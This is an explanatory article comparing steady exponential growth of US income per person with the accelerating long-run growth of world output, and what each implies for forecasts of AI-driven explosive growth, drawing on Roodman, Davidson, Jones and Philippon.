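# Constant exponential growth in frontier economies and the case for super-exponential growth

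## What are the two trends, and why do they disagree about the future?

Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1870. The growth rate of total world output, by contrast, has risen from about 0.03 percent a year in the early millennia of farming to about 0.3 percent at the end of the Middle Ages and about 3 percent in the twentieth century. Extending the American trend to 2100 gives a richer but recognisable world, whereas extending the world trend gives growth of more than 30 percent a year within decades, a pace that no large economy has ever sustained.

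The American figure refers to GDP per capita, which is the value of what a country produces in a year, corrected for inflation and divided by its population. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr put the growth of American GDP per capita at about 1.9 percent a year from 1870 to 2024, a period that includes two world wars and the Great Depression. Economists usually use the United States to represent frontier economies, meaning countries at the highest level of technology and income.

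The world figure is gross world product (GWP), the combined output of all countries. For periods without economic accounts, scholars can estimate it by multiplying population by average income. For 10,000 BCE, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year, an estimate of bare subsistence in 1990 prices, to get $1.6 billion. The same series reaches about $74 trillion by 2019.

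Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a long report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), finds that on these data annual GWP growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Another would bring what Davidson calls explosive growth, meaning GWP growth above 30 percent a year. The world economy now doubles every 20 to 30 years; at 30 percent growth it would double every two to three. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a shorter companion piece, uses electrification to illustrate a tenfold speed-up. British and American factories and homes took from 1880 to 1950 to switch to electricity, and at ten times the pace they would have taken seven years.

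### Constant and rising growth rates

On an ordinary chart, both records look much the same, flat for a long time and then steep. Economists therefore plot them on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 billion to 10 billion dollars is as tall as the step from 10 billion to 100 billion. Exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate, appears as a straight line, and a higher rate makes the line steeper. US GDP per capita since 1870 is close to a straight line. GWP over two thousand years curves upward, which indicates super-exponential growth, meaning that the percentage rate itself rises.

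A single equation covers the straight line and the upward bend. Write *y* for output, and let its growth rate depend on its level:

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{B}$$

Here *s* is a positive constant and *B* is the scale exponent, which sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the level of output. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to world population. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) builds a model of GWP on it.

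If *B* is zero, the growth rate is simply *s*, and the solution is exponential:

$$y = y_0\,e^{st}$$

where *y*₀ is output today. Size plays no part in this case. Two regions that each grow at 2 percent make up a larger region that grows at 2 percent, and nobody needs to assume that they trade or learn from each other. If *B* is above zero, size matters, and a theory of growth has to say why; the usual answer is that more people and more wealth produce more ideas, which everyone can then use. With *B* at 0.55, the value Roodman prefers for GWP, a world economy half as large would grow about a third more slowly.

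To see where a positive *B* leads, it helps to follow *y* to the power −*B* instead of *y*. By the chain rule, that quantity falls by the same amount, *sB*, every year. The solution is therefore

$$y = \left(y_0^{-B} - sBt\right)^{-1/B}$$

and once the bracket has run down to zero, output is infinite. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. The time left is

$$t_c = \frac{y_0^{-B}}{sB} = \frac{1}{B \times \text{current growth rate}}$$

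since the current growth rate is *s* times *y*₀ to the power *B*. This holds without depreciation or random shocks, both of which Roodman's full model includes. With *B* at 0.55 and growth at 3 percent, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years.

Most of the drama comes at the end. Each halving of the remaining time doubles the growth rate, so the path looks like this:

| Years from now | Growth rate if *B* = 0.55 | Output if *B* = 0.55 (today = 1) | Output at a steady 3 percent (today = 1) |
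|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.5% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.8% | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 17% | 24 | 4.5 |
| 55 | 32% | 76 | 5.2 |

The accelerating world is only about 14 percent richer than the steady one after twenty years, but more than fourteen times richer after fifty-five. For comparison, income per person that grows at 2 percent a year for 75 years, roughly from now to the end of the century, multiplies about 4.4 times, a large gain of a kind Americans have already experienced once.

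Output cannot be infinite. The growth theorist Robert Solow quipped that passing every bound eventually is different from being able to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Von Foerster and colleagues, apparently as a joke, dated infinite population to Friday 13 November 2026, but world population growth has been slowing for decades. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation fails beyond some range. He reads the projection as a direction, meaning that output might still become very large before factors the equation leaves out become dominant.

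The 61-year figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the countdown restarts whenever growth fails to rise. World growth reached 3 percent shortly after 1900. The same calculation then would have predicted infinite output in the 1960s or soon after, but growth has averaged about 3 percent ever since, so the date has kept receding. Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047, decades sooner than the simple formula, mainly because it derives the growth rate from the level of output, which implies faster growth than the world now has. On a pure curve with *B* at 0.55 that ended in 2047, GWP would have been growing at about 6.5 percent in 2019.

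### What each series measures

The two records can both be right about the past because one measures income per person in a single rich country and the other measures gross world product (GWP), the total output of all countries. Davidson notes that many economists split GWP growth into three parts: growth of income per person at the frontier, catch-up by poorer countries, and population growth.

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) reports that world output grew by 3.4 percent in 2025, and output per person in advanced economies by 1.6 percent. Population grew by 0.8 percent in the year to October 2025, according to United Nations data in DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. Subtracting the last two rates from the first leaves about one percentage point for catch-up growth. This comes from emerging and developing economies, where output per person rose by 3.4 percent, more than twice the rate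 in advanced economies. The estimate is crude because advanced economies as a group are not quite the frontier and one year is too short to establish a trend.

Two of the three parts of world growth have limited room left. Population growth peaked at over 2 percent a year in 1963 and had fallen below 1 percent by 2020 (Ortiz-Ospina 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*), and UN demographers expect it to keep falling. Catch-up growth runs out as countries close the gap with the frontier, as happened in Japan. That leaves growth in frontier income, so world growth is commonly expected to settle at 2.5 percent a year or less during this century. Roodman describes this expectation before testing it.

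Frontier income itself has grown by more than the accumulation of machines and workers can explain. By the middle of the twentieth century, economists had established that industrial countries got more value from a given amount of labour and capital in 1950 than in 1870. As a measure of technology, they use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantity of capital and labour doesn't account for. The economist Paul Romer gave the example of iron oxide, which people could once use only as a pigment. A century later, they had better instructions for using the same raw material and could put it on plastic tape to make video recordings.

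Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, so nearly all GWP growth was population growth. The rise in GWP growth from 0.03 to 0.3 percent therefore reflects a population that grew faster and faster without becoming much richer. GDP per capita leaves out this acceleration because it divides output by population.

World output per person has also accelerated over the long run, and so has GDP per capita in the United States, England and France when the series start early enough. Accelerating population growth therefore doesn't fully explain why the two trends disagree. Davidson uses GWP because it is the quantity he wants to forecast, but he acknowledges that it also provides the strongest case for explosive growth, and that output per person fits the theories of acceleration less well. That is a reason for readers who care mainly about living standards to give the GWP curve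 somewhat less weight.

### Three stances

Davidson sorts forecasts for the rest of the century into three stances.

The *standard story* is that the frontier trend continues, with income per person growing about 2 percent a year and GWP growing slightly faster because of population growth and catch-up. Davidson defines it broadly enough to include growth that slows markedly by 2100 and growth that climbs to 4 percent. Most economists seem to hold some version of it. In the most thorough expert survey that Davidson found, the average forecast for growth in world income per person was 2.1 percent a year to 2100, and every respondent thought it at least 90 percent likely that the average would stay below 5 percent. But the organisers had shown respondents growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, and did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10 percent chance. People who have just seen a century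 of steady growth tend to forecast more of it, so the survey is weak evidence for ignoring the longer record.

According to the *explosive growth story*, we should extrapolate from the long record of GWP, and growth will exceed 30 percent a year before 2100. Many simple curves fitted to the same data, not only Roodman's equation, reach 30 percent within a few decades, because in all of them the growth rate has taken less and less time to double.

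The *ignorance story* extends neither curve. Growth has increased greatly in the past, and nobody understands the causes well enough to say that it cannot happen again, so a forecaster should neither expect explosive growth nor rule it out. On the raw data alone, this is Davidson's own position, though he gives the standard story more weight for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and gives the explosive story increasing weight for more distant dates, because it draws on a longer record. This is reasonable but leaves open how fast the weight should shift, and a forecast for 2060 depends almost entirely on that. Growth could also slow. After considering theory as well as data, Davidson puts at least 10 percent on AI-driven explosive growth this century and at least 25 percent on a slowdown in which the world economy takes about 50 years to double.

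### Why forecasts about AI depend on the answer

Open Philanthropy wanted the answer as a check on its AI forecasts. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to 20 or 30 percent a year, and had estimated about a 50 percent chance of it by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. If there were strong economic grounds to expect 3 percent growth until 2100, those estimates would have to be wrong, however fast the technology improved. Davidson concluded that there are no such grounds. This check works only for AI defined by its effect on growth, because machines could outperform people at many tasks while GWP grew at 4 percent.

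Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect something close to that combination. They accept that AI capabilities are exploding, but think 4 to 5 percent growth is a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years than the forecasts of 10 to 30 percent or more that they collect from people in the AI industry. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, cover most of that range with one model. Their modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point of growth by 2030, while their extreme one reaches growth of 15 percent a year, half of Davidson's threshold.

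Such disagreements have persisted even where the two camps had incentives to find common ground. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the camps may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. The two growth records are plausible sources of those starting beliefs, since 15 percent growth is an extraordinary claim to someone who starts from 150 years of American income but much less so to someone who starts from ten thousand years of world output.

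## How steady has growth in the richest economies been?

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is weaker evidence of steady growth than it looks. Nintil, a blog on science and economics, shows this with an artificial curve that combines an exponential, noise, several temporary surges and a growth rate that rises by a tenth in 1950. An exponential still fits the curve well, because decades of compounding dwarf everything else. To judge how steady American growth has been, we therefore need to compare growth rates across separate periods, and compare the United States with countries whose charts look less straight.

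### The American record

The standard source for long-run comparisons is the Maddison Project, which collects economic historians' estimates of past incomes. Its newest release, the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023*, covers 169 countries up to 2022. Official American figures begin only in 1929, as Rhode and Sutch note in *Estimates of National Product before 1929*, so all earlier figures are reconstructions.

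The US growth rate rose during the nineteenth century, and a chart that begins in 1870 omits most of the rise. Using Maddison data, Nintil estimates that US GDP per capita has grown 1.76 percent a year since 1800 and 1.95 percent since 1870, which implies about 1.4 percent between 1800 and 1870. *Notes and Comments on Long-run Historical U.S. Economic Growth* fits trend lines to a series that starts in 1790, and finds growth of 1.73 percent a year through 2012 but only 1.06 percent in the first thirty years, which implies roughly 1.8 percent after 1820.

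For the years after 1870, the fullest breakdown comes from Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, joins official data from 1929 onward to Maddison's earlier estimates. Income per person rises from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 prices, at these rates:

| Period | Growth of US GDP per capita, percent a year |
|---|---|
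| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.13 |

The Depression is the one large interruption to steady growth. GDP per capita fell by nearly 20 percent in four years and did not pass its old peak until 1939. Had it kept growing at the pre-1929 rate, it would have been 19 percent above that peak by then, so it was still below its earlier trend. Rearmament and the war closed the remaining gap. Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, extend the pre-1929 trend forward and find that actual income met it again in 1940.

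Jones (1995) gives probably the best single argument for steady growth. He imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US GDP per capita since 1880 and extends it to forecast 1987. The forecast is off by only about 5 percent, an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the annual growth rate over those 58 years.

The figures in the table fit a constant trend less well. If the 1870–1929 growth rate had continued after 1929, Americans in 2007 would have been about 30 percent poorer than they were. The two results differ partly because the 1995 exercise used older data, and partly because it fitted a line through all the years since 1880, whereas the table compares one business-cycle peak with another. Official data also replace the reconstructions in 1929, so the change of source may account for some of the rise in growth after that year. *Sources of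 U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) calls a constant trend a reasonable first approximation but "only an approximation", which seems right. Over periods of twenty years or more, American growth has stayed between about 1.7 and 2.5 percent a year. That range is narrow compared with the tenfold changes in the long record of world output, but wide enough to make a large difference over a century.

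### Kaldor's facts and the theories built on them

In 1961, the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six "stylised facts", broad regularities that a theory of growth should reproduce even if no country fits them exactly. As Jones and Romer (2010) give them, output per worker and capital per worker grow at sustained rates, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of income going to labour and capital stay roughly constant. The sixth fact, that growth rates differ considerably even among fast-growing countries, fits poorly with a universal growth rate of 2 percent.

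The first five facts fit together neatly. Suppose that output *Y* depends on capital *K*, hours worked *L* and a technology term *Z* that makes each hour more productive:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}(ZL)^{1-\alpha}$$

where α, a number between zero and one, is capital's share of income. Dividing both sides by *Y* to the power α and solving for output per hour gives

$$\frac{Y}{L} = \left(\frac{K}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} Z$$

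If capital grows as fast as output, the bracket is constant and output per hour grows at exactly the rate of *Z*. The return on capital, α times *Y/K*, is then constant too. So a steady rate of technical progress and a steady rate of saving are enough to produce all five regularities. Economists call this a balanced growth path. American data support at least the claim that capital grows about as fast as output. In Jones's figures, the total capital stock has stayed at around three times GDP, and changes in the ratio contributed only 0.1 percentage points of the 2.5 percent annual growth in output per hour between 1948 and 2013.

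Jones remarks that all the modern growth theories, from Robert Solow's of 1956 to those of Paul Romer and others around 1990, were designed with steady exponential growth in mind. A model built to settle at a constant growth rate will project that rate forward to 2100, but the projection adds no evidence beyond the data that the designer started from. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, accept that constant growth and a constant labour share have held up remarkably well across industrial countries. They also describe constant exponential growth as an anomaly of recent history, which leaves no reason to insist that growth cannot accelerate again.

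### Testing for a change in the rate

Statisticians can test constancy more formally by allowing the trend to break. In the simplest version, income per person *y* follows

$$\log y_t = a + g\,t + \delta D_t + \gamma\,(t-T)\,D_t + u_t$$

where *g* is the original growth rate, *D* is zero up to the break year *T* and one afterwards, and *u* covers other fluctuations. A non-zero δ moves the whole line up or down. A non-zero γ changes its slope, which is the growth rate. The procedure chooses *T* from the data, so that the researcher cannot pick a convenient year.

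Ben-David and Papell applied a test of this kind to 16 countries, mostly from 1870 to 1989. Most of the countries had their break in or around a world war, while the United States, Canada and Australia had theirs in the late 1920s. Income per person grew faster after the break in 15 of the 16 countries.

Fast growth after a war might only be reconstruction. Ben-David and Papell therefore extended each country's old trend line and measured growth only after actual income had caught up with it. A country with one permanent growth rate should have slowed to that rate by then. Growth stayed well above the old rate in 13 countries. Only the United States and Canada returned close to their earlier paths, and Switzerland fitted neither pattern.

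Three later studies used longer series and allowed for more than one break. Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, found an unbroken trend in the United States and Canada, a shift in level but not in growth rate in three other rich countries, and a changed growth rate in seven rich countries and four Asian countries. Sobreira, Nunes and Rodrigues (2013), in *Characterizing economic growth paths based on new structural change tests*, found a constant trend in nine of 23 countries, a shift in level in six and a changed growth rate in eight. Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, found a changed growth rate in 13 of 19 countries.

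| Country | Old trend, percent a year (Ben-David and Papell) | Actual growth after recovery, to 1989 (Ben-David and Papell) | 1870–2008 (Sobreira and colleagues) | 1870–2006 (Kejriwal and Lopez) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.69 | 1.90 | constant trend | level shift |
| Canada | 2.39 | 2.34 | constant trend | constant trend |
| Britain | 1.08 | 1.73 | changed rate | changed rate |
| France | 1.20 | 3.14 | level shift | unclear |
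| Italy | 1.40 | 3.76 | level shift | changed rate |
| Japan | 1.91 | 5.64 | level shift | changed rate |

All these studies find that the American growth rate stayed roughly constant and the British rate rose. They disagree about France, Italy and Japan because they treat the long boom after 1945 differently. For Japan, Kejriwal and Lopez estimate growth of 7.64 percent a year from the war to 1973 and 2.76 percent afterwards, compared with an implied rate of about 1.7 percent before the war. They conclude that the growth rate changed. Sobreira and colleagues cannot statistically distinguish the prewar rate from the post-1973 rate, so they treat the boom as a temporary episode that left Japan richer but growing at its old pace. Japan's relative stagnation in recent decades makes the second interpretation more plausible. Ben-David and Papell's data stop in 1989 and so include little of this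 stagnation.

The American result is also less firm than "constant trend" suggests. Sobreira and colleagues warn that failing to detect a break is not evidence that none occurred. Tests like these apparently can't distinguish a half-point increase in annual growth, such as the one between the first two rows of Jones's table, from ordinary fluctuations. Sustained for a century, that increase would make people about 60 percent richer than they would otherwise have been.

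Economists also disagree about whether the American economy returns to a fixed trend after a slump. It might grow faster for a while and make up the lost output, or it might resume its normal growth rate from a permanently lower level. Ben-David and Papell found the first pattern in the United States. Kejriwal and Lopez, using tests meant to correct flaws in the earlier ones, found no reliable evidence of it in any of the 19 countries they studied. If they are right, the return to trend in 1940 may be due as much to war production as to any general tendency to recover. An average growth rate of 2 percent would still be a sensible forecast, but the projected income level would become more uncertain with each year ahead.

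### Is the United States a fair choice of frontier?

The usual frontier series follows the United States, which economists selected after the fact. A country that has stayed at or near the top for more than a century cannot, almost by definition, have had a long slump, and it had nobody far ahead to catch up with. Some of the steadiness of US growth is also luck, because the country escaped the destruction of two world wars. Ben-David and Papell note that it was one of the three countries in their sample that were farthest from the fighting and least damaged by it.

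Growth in Western Europe and Japan has been less steady. Free Range Statistics' *Long term economic growth rates* (2026) compares incomes since 1900 with a line joining each country's first and last years. The line fits at both ends by construction, so only the years between them are informative. Britain recovered badly from the First World War and later grew faster until the early 2000s. Japan collapsed in the Second World War, recovered strongly and then slowed. Denmark looks fairly steady apart from the war.

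Measured growth rates for these countries depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen. Kejriwal and Lopez report that French growth averaged 0.42 percent a year up to 1945, a period that includes the wartime collapse, and 2.96 percent afterwards. The old French trend in the table above is 1.20 percent. Britain's growth rate seems to have changed between 1908 and 1950, a period for which Our World in Data reports doubts about the price data.

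An alternative is to follow whichever country was ahead at the time. Britain led for much of the nineteenth century, and its old trend of about 1.1 percent a year is well below the later American rate. In 1986 Paul Romer followed the countries with the highest productivity and found that the leaders' growth rates had risen since 1700. A broader frontier gives a similar result. In Jones's data for Western Europe and the United States combined, income per person grew by 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. Measured this way, frontier growth accelerated until about the start of the twentieth century and has been roughly constant only since then. Using the United States alone makes the steady growth seem to have begun earlier and varied less.

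### Output per hour

GDP per capita is output per hour multiplied by hours worked per person, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Neither rate has been steady, but changes in one have tended to offset changes in the other.

The typical employee worked substantially fewer hours in 1970 than in 1870, when the manufacturing week was a little over 60 hours, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth* (2017). Productivity therefore had to grow faster than living standards. As the baby boomers and many more women entered the labour force in the 1960s and 1970s, hours worked per person rose, so income could grow faster than productivity.

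This happened just as productivity growth was falling. In Jones's figures for private business, growth in output per hour fell by about half, from 3.3 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 to 1.6 percent between 1973 and 1995. Growth in GDP per capita fell by only about a quarter, from 2.50 to 1.82 percent. The comparison is rough because the first measure covers only private business and the second covers the whole economy, but it suggests that a one-off change in who worked masked much of the slowdown. Productivity growth then recovered to 3.0 percent in the late 1990s and 2.7 percent up to 2007, before falling to 1.7 percent between 2007 and 2013.

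The contribution of total factor productivity varied even more. It added 3.2 percentage points a year before 1973, less than one point for the next two decades, more than two points between 1995 and 2007, and 1.1 points from then until 2013. Total growth has been steadier than its components, so the 2 percent line is weak evidence that technology itself advances at a constant pace.

### What past technologies did to the growth rate

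Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the American record to argue for caution about AI. Edison began experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and fifty years later electricity had transformed factories and cities. Combustion engines, aeroplanes, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet followed. Economists call several of these general-purpose technologies because their effects spread through the whole economy. Many also automated part of the work of research. Yet Jones writes that "apparently none of these innovations changed the long-run growth rate" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2026). The computing power on a desk today is about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, but income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

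One interpretation is that even great technologies do not permanently raise the growth rate. They make a country richer, perhaps through a few decades of faster growth, and then growth returns to its old rate. On this view, the sensible forecast is that AI will follow the same pattern.

The other interpretation is that growth would have slowed without the great inventions. Jones suggests this may be so in slides for a talk on the same subject, and adds that AI could be the next invention to keep growth at 2 percent for a while. The reasoning is that growth equals research effort multiplied by research productivity, which is the growth per unit of effort. Ideas are getting harder to find, so effort has to keep rising to hold growth constant. Jones (2025) compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run ever faster to stay in the same place.

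Steady long-run growth cannot show whether new technologies kept the growth rate from falling or had no effect on it, because we cannot observe how the United States would have grown without electricity. Departures from the trend offer some evidence. Syverson (2026) argues that past general-purpose technologies did accelerate productivity, and the years around 2000 fit that description. Growth in output per hour rose as information technology spread, then fell again, to about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s. This looks more like a growth rate that falls without a new technology and recovers with one than a rate that technologies don't affect. However, it is only one episode, and the 2008 recession also contributed to the later slowdown.

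If, as the second interpretation holds, electricity and computers each added to growth while older sources faded, then a technology that added more, or did so faster, could push the rate above 2 percent. Growth would have been steady only because earlier technologies arrived at about the pace needed to offset the decline. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth.

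Jones's argument also depends on counting general-purpose technologies only from 1870 onward. In his 2025 slides, he presents AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation, beginning with textile looms and steam engines. Those technologies came into use while growth in the West was rising from 0.15 to 1.24 percent a year. They may not have caused the rise on their own, but if they are included, the record no longer supports the claim that general-purpose technologies leave the growth rate unchanged. The claim then applies only to the technologies of the last 150 years, which amount to perhaps half a dozen cases in one country, and none of them could do most of the work that people do.

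### Could mismeasurement hide an acceleration?

All these growth rates depend on price indexes. Statisticians add up spending in current dollars, then adjust for inflation. If spending per person rises by 5 percent and the price index by 3 percent, they record 2 percent real growth. If half a point of the measured inflation was really payment for better products, true growth was 2.5 percent.

This subtraction is difficult because products change constantly. When a shop replaces an old television with a better and more expensive model, statistical agencies have to decide how much of the price difference reflects quality. When a product disappears, they often assume that its price would have moved like those of similar products still on sale, and so miss the improvement that drove it out of the market. Entirely new goods enter the index only after people have started to buy them, often after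 their steepest fall in price. GDP values a course of antibiotics at what patients or insurers pay for it, which may be a tiny fraction of what it is worth to someone with pneumonia.

The best-known estimate of the error comes from Michael Boskin's commission of economists, which reported to the US Senate in 1996. It concluded that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with 0.6 points due to new goods and unmeasured quality improvements. Consumer spending makes up roughly two-thirds of American GDP, so those 0.6 points correspond to about 0.4 points of missing GDP growth. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2019) estimates that agencies missed about half a point of growth a year from new producers displacing old ones between 1983 and 2013, and that the amount rose only slightly over the period.

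Errors of this size matter for living standards, but a constant error cannot hide an acceleration. If true growth is always half a percentage point above the measured 2 percent, it is 2.5 percent and just as steady. To hide a rise in true growth from 2 to 3 percent, the error would have had to grow by a full percentage point. Even if statisticians had measured everything perfectly in 1900 and now missed half a point a year, true growth would have risen only from about 2 to 2.5 percent. The early figures were probably not that accurate either, since they cover the arrival of electric light, cars and modern medicine.

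The growth of services could have made the error larger. Agencies more or less assume that government productivity does not grow, and other services whose output is hard to count raise similar problems. Nintil doubts that GDP figures are badly wrong, because several institutions calculate them separately and broadly agree, and because an independent project that tracked online prices found inflation close to the official rate. This is good evidence against careless or dishonest statistics, but weaker evidence that the figures measure new goods correctly, because the institutions share many methods and assumptions.

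Better measurement of the centuries before 1800 might even make the acceleration look smaller. The economic historian Gregory Clark, whom Nintil quotes, observes that many early advances were in goods ordinary people hardly bought, such as books, glass, spices and silk. Productivity measures weight each advance by spending on the product, so these advances count for very little. A consumer with modern tastes would not have found England technologically stagnant between 1200 and 1800.

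## Is the modern trend exponential, or is it slowing?

The modern record can be read as steady growth of about 2 percent a year, or as growth that has been slowing for most of the past 80 years. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argues that total factor productivity grows by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. The percentage growth rate therefore falls as productivity rises, just as a $1,000 annual raise is a shrinking percentage of a rising salary. If Philippon is right, extending the 2 percent US trend will overstate future incomes even if nothing goes wrong.

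### Constant amounts and constant percentages

Write *A* for TFP. Since Robert Solow's work in the 1950s, economists have mostly used a geometric (exponential) model, in which the logarithm of TFP follows a straight line:

$$\log A_{t+\tau} = \log A_t + g\,\tau + \text{noise}$$

In the additive model, TFP itself follows a straight line:

$$A_{t+\tau} = A_t + b\,\tau + \text{noise}$$

The expected gain in productivity next year is *gA* in the geometric model, so an economy that is twice as productive gains twice as much. In the additive model, the expected gain is *b* at any level of productivity. The growth rate in that model is therefore *b/A*, which corresponds to a scale exponent *B* of −1, compared with zero for exponential growth.

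Suppose TFP starts at 1 and gains 0.025 a year, close to the 0.0245 that Philippon estimates for the United States after 1947. Growth is 2.5 percent at first. After 40 years TFP has doubled to 2, so the same annual gain amounts to growth of 1.25 percent.

Output per worker grows faster than TFP because people invest part of any extra output, which adds to the capital each worker uses. On the balanced growth path described earlier, output per worker grows as fast as the technology term *Z*, and TFP is *Z* to the power 1 − α. Output per worker therefore grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as TFP, or 1.5 times as fast if capital's share α is one third.

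| Year | TFP | TFP growth | Output per worker | Growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.0 | 3.75% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.67% | 1.8 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 2.0 | 1.25% | 2.8 | 1.88% |
| 60 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 4.0 | 1.5% |
| 80 | 3.0 | 0.83% | 5.2 | 1.25% |

Output per worker therefore curves upward even though TFP doesn't. Its yearly gain rises by about 70 percent over the 80 years, while its growth rate falls by two thirds. The upward curve is easy to mistake for an exponential. An exponential drawn through the values for years 40 and 80 differs from it by at most about 3 percent between those years, which is about the size of an ordinary recession.

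A single jump in *b* can hide the slowdown for even longer. Philippon sets American TFP at 1 in 1890 and estimates that it gained 0.017 a year until 1933 and 0.057 a year afterwards. TFP growth therefore fell from 1.7 percent to about 1 percent, jumped to 3.3 percent, and then fell to about 0.7 percent by 2019. A straight line through the whole period on a logarithmic chart shows steady growth of 1.6 percent a year. The rise in hours worked per person from the 1960s also helped hide the slowdown in GDP per capita.

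Fitting curves to past income is a poor test of whether growth is exponential or slowing. Philippon finds that a quadratic curve fits 130 years of US GDP per capita slightly better than an exponential, but both look like good fits. The exponential misses the last years by about $8,000 per person, or 13 percent, which is hard to see on a logarithmic axis.

The choice of model makes a large difference to forecasts. If population stays constant, Philippon's exponential model forecasts that output will double between 2020 and 2060, with a range of 1.6 to 2.6 times its 2020 level. The additive model forecasts 1.6 times the 2020 level, with a range of 1.4 to 1.8. If we extend the central forecasts to 2100, output reaches about 4.2 times its 2020 level under the exponential model and 2.3 times under the additive model.

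### Forecasts as a test

Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 who have US TFP data going back to 1947. One fits an exponential and the other a straight line, and each extends it to 2019. The straight line comes close to actual TFP, while the exponential ends up far too high. If TFP started at 1 in 1947 and gained exactly 0.0245 a year, an exponential through its 1947 and 1983 levels would be about 28 percent too high by 2019.

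The result from a single split of the data could be due to chance, so Philippon repeats the exercise for every year since 1900, using a slowly updated average of past growth to forecast TFP ten and twenty years ahead. At ten years, the typical error is 8.6 percent of average TFP for the additive model and 10.7 percent for the exponential one. At twenty years, it is 14.5 percent for the additive model and 20.9 percent for the exponential one.

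The exponential model does worse mainly because it relies on old growth rates. At 1 percent growth, an exponential and a straight line with the same starting slope differ by only about 0.5 percent after ten years. But if the percentage rate has been falling, an average of past rates is too high, while an average of past gains is still about right. The test is therefore good evidence that TFP's percentage growth rate has been falling, but weaker evidence that it has followed the exact path additive growth implies.

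Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, turn the exercise into a formal comparison. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) They use American data from 1890 to 2022, without the war years 1942 to 1946, and let both *b* and *g* drift over time. From each year's data, each model produces a probability distribution for TFP ten years later. The model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and these scores add up over the years to a cumulative score *S*. The weight on the additive model is then

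$$w = \frac{\pi_A\, e^{\gamma (S_A - S_G)}}{\pi_A\, e^{\gamma (S_A - S_G)} + \pi_G}$$

where π is the weight each model starts with. The exponential model starts with 0.9 and the additive one with 0.1. Setting γ to 1 would give the standard Bayesian formula, but Jones and colleagues set it to 0.25, because noisy data can easily produce a lead of 3 points by chance. Such a lead would raise the additive weight from 10 to 69 percent under the standard formula, but only to 19 percent under theirs.

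The weight stays near 10 percent until about the 1970s, then climbs to nearly 100 percent and remains there apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The additive model's mean squared error at ten years is less than half that of the exponential model.

Data up to 1960 could not decide between the models. One reason is that growth before the First World War was slow. If *g* is the growth rate and σ the size of the noise, the two curves separate by *n* times the noise only after roughly

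$$t \approx \frac{\sqrt{2n\sigma}}{g}$$

years. With noise of 1 percent and a required gap of twice that, this takes 10 years at 2 percent growth but 20 years at 1 percent, even for someone who knows the initial trend exactly. The other reason is the break around 1930. Two straight lines, the later one steeper, look much like an exponential. When Jones and colleagues use only the years 1909 to 1949, which Solow analysed in 1957, the weights barely move from their starting values. They conclude that Solow's choice was reasonable at the time.

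### Other countries and professional forecasters

Jones and colleagues compare the typical errors of the additive and exponential models at ten years for 23 countries since 1950. The additive model has the smaller error in 22 countries, and in the median country its error is 56 percent of the exponential model's. The exception in their table is Greece, although they name Ireland in the text, where GDP is an unreliable guide to national income. TFP in South Korea and Taiwan also rose almost linearly during decades of very fast growth. China's record is ambiguous because its growth took off around 1980, much as America's did around 1930.

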